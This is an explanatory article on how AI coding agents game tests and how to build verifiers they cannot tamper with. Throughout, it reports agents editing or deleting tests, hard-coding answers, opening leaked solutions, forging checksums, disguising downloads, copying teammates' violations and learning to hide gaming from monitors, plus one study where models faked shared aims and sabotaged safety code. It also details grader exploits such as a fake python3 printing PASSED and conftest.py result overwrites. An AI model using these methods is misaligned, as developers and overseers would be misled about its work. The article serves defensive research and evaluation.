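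Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects on how often models gamed the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5 gamed 92 percent of them under loose instructions, even though these forbade changing the tests. The strictest instructions told the agent to stop if a test contradicted the specification and not to fit the code to the test. Under these, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 percent, and o3's fell from above 85 percent to 33 percent. Stricter instructions did not significantly change how many of the original, solvable problems the models solved. They reduced gaming less on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 66 percent with looser instructions and 54 percent with strict ones.

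Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero, as expected, since the agents could not see the wrong values they would have to match. However, the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly edited tests, but it did not stop agents from writing special cases or redefining equality.

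A simpler remedy was to let agents end the run by asking for human intervention. This cut GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Allowing several submissions with feedback, instead of one, raised the average pass rate across models from 33 to 38 percent on the conflicting tasks and from 80 to 83 percent on the original tasks.

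These rates describe agents that had no honest way to pass, which is unusual in real work. Gabor and colleagues also point out that many developers would welcome an agent correcting a plainly wrong test if they had not forbidden it. Their benchmark, EvilGenie, consists mostly of solvable problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four newer models on both sets of tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 gamed 78 to 100 percent of the impossible tasks but at most 2 percent of those in EvilGenie. A model's gaming rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

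### Answers left within reach

Roth and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether agents fetch answers that are within reach. To each of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench, in which an agent works through a computer's command line, they added a folder called `admin` containing the reference solution, the tests that would grade the work, and a note describing both. A file monitor recorded every access to these files, so nobody had to judge afterwards whether the agent had looked.

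Each agent worked under five conditions, one with no warning and four with increasingly specific ones. The percentages show the share of runs in which the agent accessed the solution or the tests:

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Do not exploit an information leak | Do not access solution or test files | Do not read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
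| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a developer who knew about a leak could close it. Under that warning, four of the five models still opened the files in 12 to 25 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more often than with no warning. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks. Half of the agents that opened them did so within the first quarter of the run, so many failed attempts cannot be the usual explanation.

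Specific prohibitions worked better but left room for interpretation. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of `admin`, but it ran the scripts inside and reasoned that running a file was different from reading it. Claude Opus 5, when warned about a leak, consulted the reference solution and justified this by saying it was looking for the method rather than taking the answer.

An agent sometimes opens a planted file without trying to deceive the user. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests and that this was why its program matched them so well. It offered to redo the work without them. The benchmark still counts that run as a hack. The benchmark also misses other kinds of gaming because its monitor checks only the planted files.

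### Rates for newer models

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five existing benchmarks, without planting anything. The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult software issues. For each pair of models below, the first two rates cover tasks that both models passed:

| Developer | Earlier model | Next model compared | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
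| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The percentages are the share of passed tasks with at least one confirmed violation. In most violations, the agents found the official fix in the project's version history. Across all five benchmarks, these violations fell from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 for GPT-6 Astra, and from 33 for Fable 5 to 7 for Fable 5.1.

Part of the drop comes from how the rate is calculated. A model that stops copying the repair and cannot solve the task otherwise fails, and failed tasks are not counted. However, on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent, so this explains only about 7 percentage points of the drop. A larger uncertainty is that the runs did not all give agents the same access to the version history and the internet, so Luo and colleagues do not credit the improvement to better alignment.

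The pattern was weaker on Terminal Bench 2.1, where the rate fell from 13 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 1.5 percent for Fable 5 to 3 percent for Fable 5.1.

### Copying a teammate

Agents increasingly work in teams where they can read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether this spreads gaming, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem had a faulty test that correct code would fail, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code to get past it. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote such code in 7 percent of cases when they worked alone.

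The teams shared a file listing each member's previous submission and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted violation, 94 percent committed one too, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Agents may treat acceptance as permission. Among 68 agents who worked alone and had no teammate's work to imitate, a single sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests led 30 to break the rule. The shared file may also have shown agents how to get past the test. Vaid's results fit both explanations, because agents copied accepted violations most often but also copied many that the file marked as rejected.

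Catching violations in review does not reliably prevent more of them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 violations, yet 59 of 172 agents who could see the rejected code still broke the rule. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule when they had no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a violation, most agents copied it even after a warning.

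In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted violation, it reported the faulty test and did not copy the violation. That may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' gaming far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The experiments also put a faulty test in every problem and planted the first violation in most cases, so they show how gaming spreads under conditions that favour it, but not how often it starts in ordinary teams.

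### Judges, hidden tests and edit detection

Gabor and colleagues compared three ways of detecting gaming: running hidden tests, recording changes to the test files, and asking language models to judge the final code. They gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems with test files that the agents could read and edit. They kept back up to 30 percent of the test cases as hidden tests, which the agents did not know existed. People then reviewed the submissions that any of the methods had flagged.

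Failing a hidden test was weak evidence of gaming. Across three coding agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven of these were gamed, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Passing the hidden tests did not rule out a heuristic solution either, since three of Claude Code's passed them all.

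Edit detection was also imprecise. In one case, it flagged Google's Gemini CLI for removing a time limit from the test script, but the submitted program was correct under the original script too. Gemini CLI also deleted the script five times, always after its code had passed. The researchers suspected that it had learned to clean up temporary files.

The model judges did best. On the problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases. However, only 12 of the 308 submissions from Claude Code and Codex were gamed, so the figures cannot show much about rare mistakes. People also reviewed mainly the flagged submissions, so a gamed submission that every method missed would probably have counted as honest.

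Both agents and judges had more trouble with the nine problems whose specifications were ambiguous. One problem asked for any pair of numbers meeting certain conditions, but its tests accepted only one arbitrary pair. Codex hard-coded test cases in four of these nine problems, compared with one of the other 145. GPT-5, acting as a judge, made two false alarms and missed two cases among the nine, partly because it could not see the tests and mistook code that matched a wrong test for an honest error. Tests that reject correct code can therefore encourage gaming and make it harder to detect.

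Judges do much worse on large projects. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models review records of gamed runs, and the models caught 86 to 89 percent of them on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks. In one missed case, Claude Opus 4.1 had to make the web framework Django stop relying on two outdated setting names. It first wrote code that preferred the new names, as the task required. When the altered test failed, it changed the code to prefer the old ones and said this preserved backward compatibility. The monitor accepted that explanation, which would be a good reason in another task.

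### Penalising shortcuts during training

Gaming matters most when a pass is a training reward, because training makes whatever earned the reward more likely. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, studied this while training a version of Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo on software issues. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that did not need it. It then had an automated reviewer look for seven behaviours that might lead to a gamed pass:

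| Behaviour | Share of runs (%) | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0 | 51.6 |
| Searching the project's history for the repair | 21.1 | 56.6 |
| Choosing code according to how the grader works | 8.8 | 56.4 |
| Altering the runner or its environment | 8.3 | 41.5 |
| Looking up information about the repair elsewhere | 7.0 | 61.7 |
| Retrieving the repair itself | 4.3 | 72.3 |
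| Altering the tests or expected results | 3.7 | 47.3 |
| All runs | | 60.0 |

Retrieving the repair was the only shortcut associated with a clearly higher pass rate than average. The team concluded that its precautions had reduced the advantage of several other shortcuts. The table is not enough to establish this, because agents may try a shortcut mainly when they are already failing, which would make the pass rate low even if the shortcut helped. The categories are also broad. For example, altering the tests includes a case where an agent was told to leave the tests alone but created an extra test file to reproduce a bug.

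The team then added a monitor to training that searched each run's commands, network use and file edits for suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix online, and reduced the reward when it found one. Periodically, another agent reviewed recent runs for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list of patterns.

Averaged across three versions of SWE-bench, monitored training reduced the share of runs that passed and triggered the monitor from 28.57 to 0.56 percent. The share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The overall pass rate therefore fell from about 69 to 61 percent, so anyone looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitored model was worse.

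However, the same monitor determined both the penalty and which passes counted as "clean", so a model that learned a shortcut missing from the monitor's list would also have improved its clean score. The regular search for new shortcuts makes this less likely, but a separate check, such as human review of a sample of clean passes, would give stronger evidence that the model had learned to solve more of the tasks.

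Penalising a model for gaming tests can teach it to hide the gaming. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which developers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of gaming in its written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept gaming tests but stopped writing down its intention to do so. Later work found that models can also learn to conceal gaming when the penalty applies only to their final actions, and that this concealment carries over to new tasks.

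Models do not always learn to game tests during training, even when the tests can be gamed. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier, but Qwen 3 models learned to exploit them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to. EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 percent. When asked, both used them in about 35 percent of cases, so the models differed mostly in how inclined they were to use exploits.

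In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that learns to game its training tasks can also misbehave elsewhere. Its researchers gave a model documents describing certain shortcuts, then trained it on coding tasks where those shortcuts worked, most of which were hard to solve honestly. Once it had learned to game them, the model also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims and by trying to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misconduct, although it still used them.

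### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a proxy, such as passing tests, in place of the true goal. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let *J₁*(π) be the true reward that a policy earns on average and *J₂*(π) its average proxy reward. The two rewards are "hackable" on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, for which

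*J₁*(π) < *J₁*(π′) and *J₂*(π) > *J₂*(π′)

Moving from π′ to π then improves the proxy and worsens the true result. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are "unhackable".

Suppose an agent can submit a correct `merge_intervals`, the faulty one, or one that crashes, and the only test is `test_overlap`. The true reward is 1 for correct code, and the proxy reward is 1 for passing the test. If the agent submits the correct version with probability *c* and the faulty one with probability *f*, the expected true reward is *J₁* = *c* and the expected proxy reward is *J₂* = *c* + *f*.

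First consider only agents that always submit the same version:

| Policy | True reward *J₁* | Proxy reward *J₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 | 1 |
| Always faulty | 0 | 1 |
| Always crashing | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards don't rank any pair of rows in opposite orders, so they are unhackable on this set, even though the test accepts faulty code. They become hackable if we add an agent that submits the correct version half the time and the crashing one otherwise. That agent scores 0.5 on both rewards, while the agent that always submits faulty code scores lower on the true reward (0) but higher on the proxy (1).

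The main theorem extends this result to any set of policies that contains an "open" subset, which roughly means that every probability in some policy can shift slightly in any direction without leaving the set. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and unless two such sums increase in the same direction, some small change will raise one and lower the other. In the example, an agent could move 0.1 of probability from the correct version to the faulty one, and another 0.1 from the crashing version to the faulty one. The proxy reward would rise by 0.1 and the true reward would fall by 0.1. The theorem still applies when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because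 those sets also contain open subsets.

Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not reproduce the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a missing condition to the theorem, which excludes sets whose policies differ along only a single line. The theorem does not guarantee that a developer's test suite is such a proxy.

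The theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. They also do not show how likely gaming is or how much harm it does. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank two policies in opposite orders, even by a tiny margin and even if no training process would ever reach those policies. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". The Qwen Team cites the theorem when calling reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

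*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking less strictly, as training on the proxy that leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy had. By this definition, an agent that learns to write more correct functions and also to game a few tests is not reward hacking, though some of its passes are still false.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation. In the three-version example, a test with [1,10) and [2,3) would be enough, because the faulty function would fail it and the proxy would then equal the true reward. A real agent can write many other wrong versions, some of which would also pass this test.

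## Running the tests where the agent cannot change the result

Most coding agents work in a container, an isolated set of files and programs that behaves much like a separate computer. It is easiest to run the final tests in the same container, because the project is already installed there. But the agent could have changed anything in it, so the result can be wrong even if the test files are intact.

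### What else affects a verdict

The result of `test_overlap` depends on more than the file that contains it. The shell has to find Python, Python has to load pytest and the project's settings, and the code may use libraries stored elsewhere on the machine. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a scripted agent that edits no source files but replaces the `python3` program with a script that prints "PASSED". The benchmark's original verifier restored the test files but not the programs, so it gave this agent a full score.

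An agent can also change test results through settings files. pytest automatically loads files named `conftest.py`, which can change how it runs and reports tests. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the agent adds such a file to overwrite each test's recorded outcome. In another attack, the agent replaces a download tool that the test setup later uses, and the replacement installs a modified test runner. Code that runs during one test can also change the result of the next. For example, a Terminal Bench task requires a program that works in both Python and C, and its tests run the program as Python first. The Python code can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer.

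Honest agents can also cause wrong verdicts. Python saves compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the source's size and timestamp have not changed. Dan and colleagues found that an agent had set its changes aside with Git and then restored them, which left an outdated copy that Python treated as current, so the verifier tested the old code. In 13 other runs, agents rebuilt a component with one version of Node while the grader used another, and the grader crashed, so those runs counted as failures.

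### A protected run, step by step

A protected run keeps the agent's source changes and discards the rest of its workspace:

1. Stop the agent and every program it left running. Otherwise, a background process could wait for the result and rewrite it.
2. Save the agent's changes as a patch, a file that lists the differences from the starting version. Include only files where a solution belongs, such as the one containing `merge_intervals`. The benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) ignores the workspace's own Git settings at this point, because an agent could use them to hide an edit.
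3. Apply the patch to a fresh copy of the environment. This copy should come from a saved image with a known digest, a fingerprint of its contents, so that nobody can substitute an image with different software.
4. Restore the official tests, their data and their settings, and delete any files the agent added that would interfere with them.
5. Run the submitted code under a user account that cannot write the result or read the expected outputs. Block network access unless the tests need it.
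6. Have a separate process collect the outcomes and record the verdict. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) collects them in memory through its own plugin, because submitted code could forge a report file.

An ordinary pytest file cannot fully meet the fifth requirement. The expected value [1,6) and the function under test are in the same process, so the function's code can inspect or alter the test. To separate them, the test has to run the function in a separate process, send it the intervals and read back its answer.

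The verdict should also depend on a list of named tests. As pytest's skip markers and filters show, exit code 0 does not mean that every intended test ran. A stricter rule takes a few lines:

```python
REQUIRED = {"test_overlap", "test_nested", "test_empty"}

def verdict(outcomes):
    return all(outcomes.get(name) == "passed" for name in REQUIRED)
```

Here `outcomes` gives the result of each test by name. The verdict is false if a required test is missing, skipped or marked as an expected failure. SWE-Bench Pro has two lists of required tests for each task. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair, while "pass-to-pass" tests check that the repair has not broken anything else.

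Before using this setup, a developer should run it on a known correct solution, which must pass, and on an empty patch, which must fail. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon does this for the system that grades its agents during training. The check rejected two tasks from SWE-bench Verified because the empty patch passed on both.

### SWE-Bench Pro V2's locked protocol

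Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026 with 642 tasks, after repairing or removing faulty ones. Network access had inflated scores on the earlier version. A frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and when the researchers blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those 351.

Under V2's "locked protocol", the agent can reach only the server that runs its language model. The researchers also disable web tools that work outside the container and remove the official fix from the project's history. When the agent stops, the system saves its patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the task's image and runs the verifier there. If the result differs from the one in the agent's workspace, the system repeats this clean run twice and takes the majority of the three results.

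Dan and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 5 with the network open. In 32 of 642 runs, it contacted code-hosting sites such as GitHub, and in 25 of those runs it downloaded the repository it was supposed to repair. Contacting these sites does not prove that the agent copied a solution, but the lock prevented all such contact. The lock also blocked a request from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had disguised a download of Go code as traffic to its language model.

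When downloads were blocked, some agents forged what they could not download. Projects in the Go language store downloaded modules, or packages of code, in a cache with checksums that identify their contents. In three tasks, Gemini fabricated checksums or edited the cache. Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, invented a module version and a matching checksum. All these submissions passed in the agent's own workspace, but none passed in the clean container because the patch did not include the forgeries.

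A clean container does not detect a forgery inside the patch. For example, an agent can write an imitation of a missing library, add it to the project and use Go's `replace` setting to redirect the program to it. The researchers search patches for such redirections, for checksums of modules that the image does not contain, and for large new folders that resemble an outside library. They also search the records of each run for successful downloads and changes to module caches. These audits need judgment because projects sometimes include a copy of a library for good reasons.

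The protocol reopens the network during grading because 32 tasks download dependencies while their tests run. Submitted code could in principle use that connection.

V2's verifier also reverts agents' edits to the tests automatically, whereas the old instructions told agents not to make them. It restores every file that the official test patch touches, along with modified test data, with exceptions for six tasks whose reference solutions change that data. This also removed a source of false failures: in 44 earlier runs, the verifier could not install the official tests because an agent had edited a data file they needed to update.

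### When the submitted code attacks the verifier

Even in a fresh container, the tests have to run the agent's code, which can tamper with them while it runs. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, November 2026), a benchmark of 69 projects, has a verifier designed to guard against this. In each project, the agent is given 5 to 15 large requests and builds each one on its own earlier code. Zeng, Liu and Lin write that the verifier grades every request in a separate container and rebuilds the program from source, so a doctored program in the workspace has no effect. It runs the code under a restricted account that cannot write the reward or read the expected outputs. The reward is zero if the build fails, a group of tests runs fewer cases than it declares, or grading exceeds its time limit.

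The researchers attacked early versions of their own verifiers and added a defence after each success:

| Project | Attack | Result | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| File server | A background process rewrote the reward file | The step passed | The score travels through a channel the agent cannot write to |
| Arquillian, a Java project | A fake test runner reported every test as passing | The step passed | The verifier loads its own runner first |
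| Go toolchain | A program read the expected outputs from disk | 62 of 133 cases passed | Only the administrator account can read those files |
| BoringSSL, a cryptography library | A cache returned stored answers for repeated inputs | A function ran 194 times faster, against 38 times for the reference solution | The inputs change on every timed call |

This design uses file permissions to protect expected outputs that are in the same container as the submitted code. SplitBench, which Houlamy and colleagues built, keeps the expected outputs outside the container. A small program called an adapter runs the submitted code and returns its outputs to a trusted program outside, which holds the expected answers. For `merge_intervals`, the adapter would receive [1,10) and [2,3), and the faulty function would return [1,3). The trusted program would compare this with [1,10) and reject it. Code that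 took over the adapter could not pass by reporting that all tests had succeeded, because the trusted program checks the returned intervals.

AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, to this design at a median cost of about $10 each. The agents also wrote 429 attacks during the conversions, of which the original graders accepted 230. SplitBench accepted none, but a conversion was approved only if SplitBench rejected the attacks. Stronger evidence came from a later experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass the finished tasks without solving them. It succeeded in 64 of 307 completed attempts, none through a flaw in SplitBench itself. The researchers had forbidden it to attack the container's isolation or the network controls, so the experiment did not test those.

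In three of the successful attempts, the submitted code took over the adapter and produced acceptable answers without implementing the feature the task asked for. SplitBench can check an answer but not how the code produced it. For regression tests in 87 of the 112 converted DeepSWE tasks, SplitBench also still accepts the original runner's report, which submitted code could forge.

### Hardening verifiers automatically

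Designing such defences by hand takes time, and many benchmarks need them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three models to try to cheat on 1,860 tasks without seeing the verifiers' code. The models succeeded on 409 (22 percent). The researchers then built a system in which a weaker model repairs verifiers well enough to resist cheating by stronger models.

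The system starts by running a reference solution and recording which files it changes. These become the list of files that it will copy from the agent's workspace to a fresh container for grading. Next, one agent reads the verifier's code and tries to pass without doing the task. If it succeeds, a second agent repairs the verifier or shortens the list of copied files. The cycle runs for up to 15 rounds, and every repair has to meet three conditions:

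- A reviewer finds that it does not weaken the checks or change the task.
- Known honest solutions still pass.
- A new agent can solve the task without seeing the verifier or a reference solution.

One task involved a faulty calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library. At first the system copied the whole project folder, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The repairing agent limited the copying to one source file and added protected tests. The attacker then disabled the function the tests used to compare numbers. When the repairing agent wrote a new comparison function, the attacker overwrote that too, so the repairing agent put the comparisons directly into the tests. Later attacks invented answers for the tested cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and further repairs blocked them. Claude Opus 5 then failed in all three attempts to cheat the final version, but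 succeeded in all three against a version that the system had repaired only once, in response to attacks collected in advance.

The next table gives the results for Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, after the smaller model GPT-5.6 Luna had done the hardening. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that succeeded:

| Type of attempt | Original verifier | Separate container | After the repair cycle |
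|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 93.1 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Cheating without hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
| Cheating with descriptions of known exploits | 95.4 | 18.3 | 5.2 |
| Cheating after reading the verifier's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |

Running the tests in a separate container stopped most of the known exploits but barely hindered an agent that had read the verifier. The repairs helped more, but Opus 5, after reading the verifier, still cheated in at least one of three attempts on 72 percent of the tasks. Hardening cost about $1.45 per task, not counting some of the review calls.

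Without the three conditions on repairs, the success rate of agents that had read the verifier fell further, to 57.5 percent, but the success rate of honest work also fell, to 71.2 percent. The system had made cheating harder partly by rejecting good solutions. Even with the conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success rate fell from 92.5 to 84.5 percent on SETA, another set of terminal tasks.

### The same protection for an ordinary team

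Many software teams already run their tests on a CI server. To make its verdict independent of the agent, they need to protect the tests, the server's instructions and the rules for accepting a change. On GitHub, a file named CODEOWNERS assigns parts of a project to people or teams:

```
/tests/         @example/test-owners
/conftest.py    @example/test-owners
/pytest.ini     @example/test-owners
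/.github/       @example/build-owners
```

The last line covers the workflow files that define what the server runs, and CODEOWNERS itself if the team keeps it in the same folder. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that administrators can require an owner's approval before anyone merges a change. Microsoft's *Enforce governance with GitHub controls* warns that ownership is only advisory without that setting, and advises teams to treat removing or renaming a required check as high risk. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) introduced a newer option that lets an organisation apply the same approval rule across many projects.

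The agent's account must not have permission to change or bypass these rules, and a person should give the approval. Administrators can now let GitHub's Copilot agent give binding approvals, so they should exclude tests and workflow files from that permission.

The server can then replace the agent's copy of the tests with the approved one from the main branch:

```bash
rm -rf tests
git checkout origin/main -- tests pytest.ini
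pytest tests
```

Without the first line, Git would leave in place a `tests/conftest.py` that the agent had added. The server should also compare the names of the passing tests with the approved list and run each job on a fresh machine.

This arrangement is weaker than SplitBench because the submitted code still runs inside pytest's process and could tamper with it. But any code that did so would have to be in the patch, where a reviewer could notice that it has nothing to do with merging intervals.

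A developer working alone can run the tests on a second machine. *Beyond the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a trusted computer that runs the checks outside the agent's sandbox and issues a signed receipt identifying the exact version of the code and the environment. The agent cannot reach the signing key, so it cannot fake a receipt the way it could fake the pasted summary line that Holloran requires.

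### When an agent may change a test

A complete ban on editing tests would block ordinary work. *Testing with Coding Agents* reports that about 60 percent of 114,134 merged changes to 391 Java projects touched test code. Among changes of similar size within the same project, the odds of adding tests were about 1.5 times higher when an agent had taken part, while the odds of modifying existing tests were 24 to 30 percent lower and the odds of deleting any were 23 to 49 percent lower. A rule that lets agents add tests freely but requires approval for changing or deleting existing ones would therefore not affect much of their testing work.

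Some test edits are necessary because the specification has changed. Suppose the developer decides that `merge_intervals` must return the fewest possible intervals. A test that accepts the pair [1,3) and [3,6) is then wrong, and somebody has to change it to require [1,6). *Multi-step SWE* has similar cases, such as a new version of the Lua language that changes some numerical results. In those cases, the benchmark's verifier supplies the new expected values, and the agent cannot influence them.

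Other edits only make the tests agree with the agent's code. Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench, which used the official tests, with the original graders, which used the tests as the agent had left them. The verdicts agreed on 98.7 percent of 1,374 submissions. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the tests to fit its code or had added tests that did not compile.

A team can keep the two kinds of edit apart with a few rules:

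- The agent may add tests, but the server runs them separately and does not count them towards the verdict.
- To alter, delete or skip an existing test, the agent submits a separate change that quotes the part of the specification that makes the old test wrong.
- A person decides on that change before the server judges the code that depends on it. The server shows which of the old tests the new code fails.
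- The same rules apply to test data, stored expected outputs and the runner's settings.

### False failures and slower runs

Correct code can fail its tests in a stricter environment. Yan and colleagues ran the reference patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under several conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 of them. For 11 of those, blocking outgoing network traffic was enough to change the verdict. Developers therefore need to test the reference solution under the exact conditions they will use for grading.

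Checking a repair against known solutions may still miss a problem that affects only other solutions. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues hardened one task that asked for a command-line image classifier. A repair shortened the list of copied files, and all 11 known solutions still passed. A new, legitimate solution then failed because it needed `cli_tool.py`, which was no longer on the list. The system rejected the repair and restored the file.

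Some work does not fit into a patch. Harbor, the framework that runs Terminal Bench tasks, added separate containers for grading in May 2026. With this setup, the grader receives only copied files, so it cannot examine a server that the agent left running (Harbor, 2026). SplitBench excludes such tasks, along with those that set a speed target. It also wrongly rejected seven submissions because they contained symbolic links (files that point to other files).

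Fresh environments take time as well. At Amazon, creating one took a median of 17.4 seconds if the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds if it already had a copy. One developer would hardly notice the delay, but a training system creates millions of environments. Waiting for fresh grading environments took up 4.5 to 6.8 percent of a training step. Keeping environments ready in advance reduced the typical wait from 6.2 to 0.12 seconds, but required reserving about two and a half times as much processor time. Yan and colleagues could not establish that this made training faster overall, and Amazon creates its environments on demand by default.

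### Weak tests in a protected run

Most of the successful attacks on SplitBench needed no tampering. Of the 64 attempts that passed without solving the task, 47 exploited weak tests inherited by the benchmark, across 34 of the 180 tasks. One task asks the agent to count the tokens, or pieces of text, in a dataset and write the number to a file. Its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the file, so one agent wrote every number below ten million.

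A protected run guarantees which tests produced the verdict, but it is no evidence that those tests are good. If `test_overlap` is the only official test, the faulty `merge_intervals` will pass it in a clean container too.

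## Tests the agent cannot read

A clean container does not stop an agent that has read `test_overlap` from writing code for that one case. Developers can guard against this by splitting the tests into visible tests, which the agent can read and run while it works, and hidden tests, also called held-out tests, which the developer runs on the submitted code. If a hidden test calls `merge_intervals` with [1,10) and [2,3), code that fits only `test_overlap` will fail, and so will the original faulty version.

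Hiding the test file from the agent is not enough, because an agent that receives the test results can learn from them what the tests check, and it may find the tests or the answers somewhere else.

### Overfitting in automatic program repair

Software engineers faced this problem before language models wrote code. GenProg, a tool that repairs C programs, starts from a faulty program and a test suite. It makes random patches by deleting pieces of code or copying pieces from elsewhere in the program, recombines the patches that pass more tests, and stops when one passes them all. Most early evaluations of such tools judged the final patch by the same tests that guided the search.

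In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues used one set of tests to find patches and another to evaluate them. They took 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that a tool generated to exercise every branch of a reference solution. GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, searched for patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the generated tests on each patch that passed. The median patch passed 75 percent of the generated tests. When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, the repair tools were more likely to make it worse than better.

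Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, which means that the result fits the examples used to produce it but does poorly on new ones. Patches overfitted less when the tools searched with more of the tests. Patches found using the instructor's tests also did much better on the generated tests than patches found using the generated tests did on the instructor's.

The students also overfitted, even though the course's grading system had told them only how many tests ran and how many passed. Their repairs did not do clearly better on the other suite than the tools' patches did. Some of the students' failures may have been ordinary beginners' mistakes, but hiding the tests still did not make passing them reliable evidence that the code was correct.

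Qi, Long and colleagues examined patches for larger programs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects. For 37 of those 55, none of the reported patches gave correct outputs even on the original tests, because some test scripts checked only that the program returned exit code 0. GenProg had correctly patched 2 of the 105 defects.

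Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give correct outputs on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, by removing a line or block of code or making the program return or exit early. Some patches removed features that users wanted or introduced security vulnerabilities. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 defects. When they gave GenProg stronger tests that exposed the faults in its earlier patches, it found no patches. The stronger tests prevented false passes but did not enable GenProg to find the right repairs.

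### Visible features and hidden combinations

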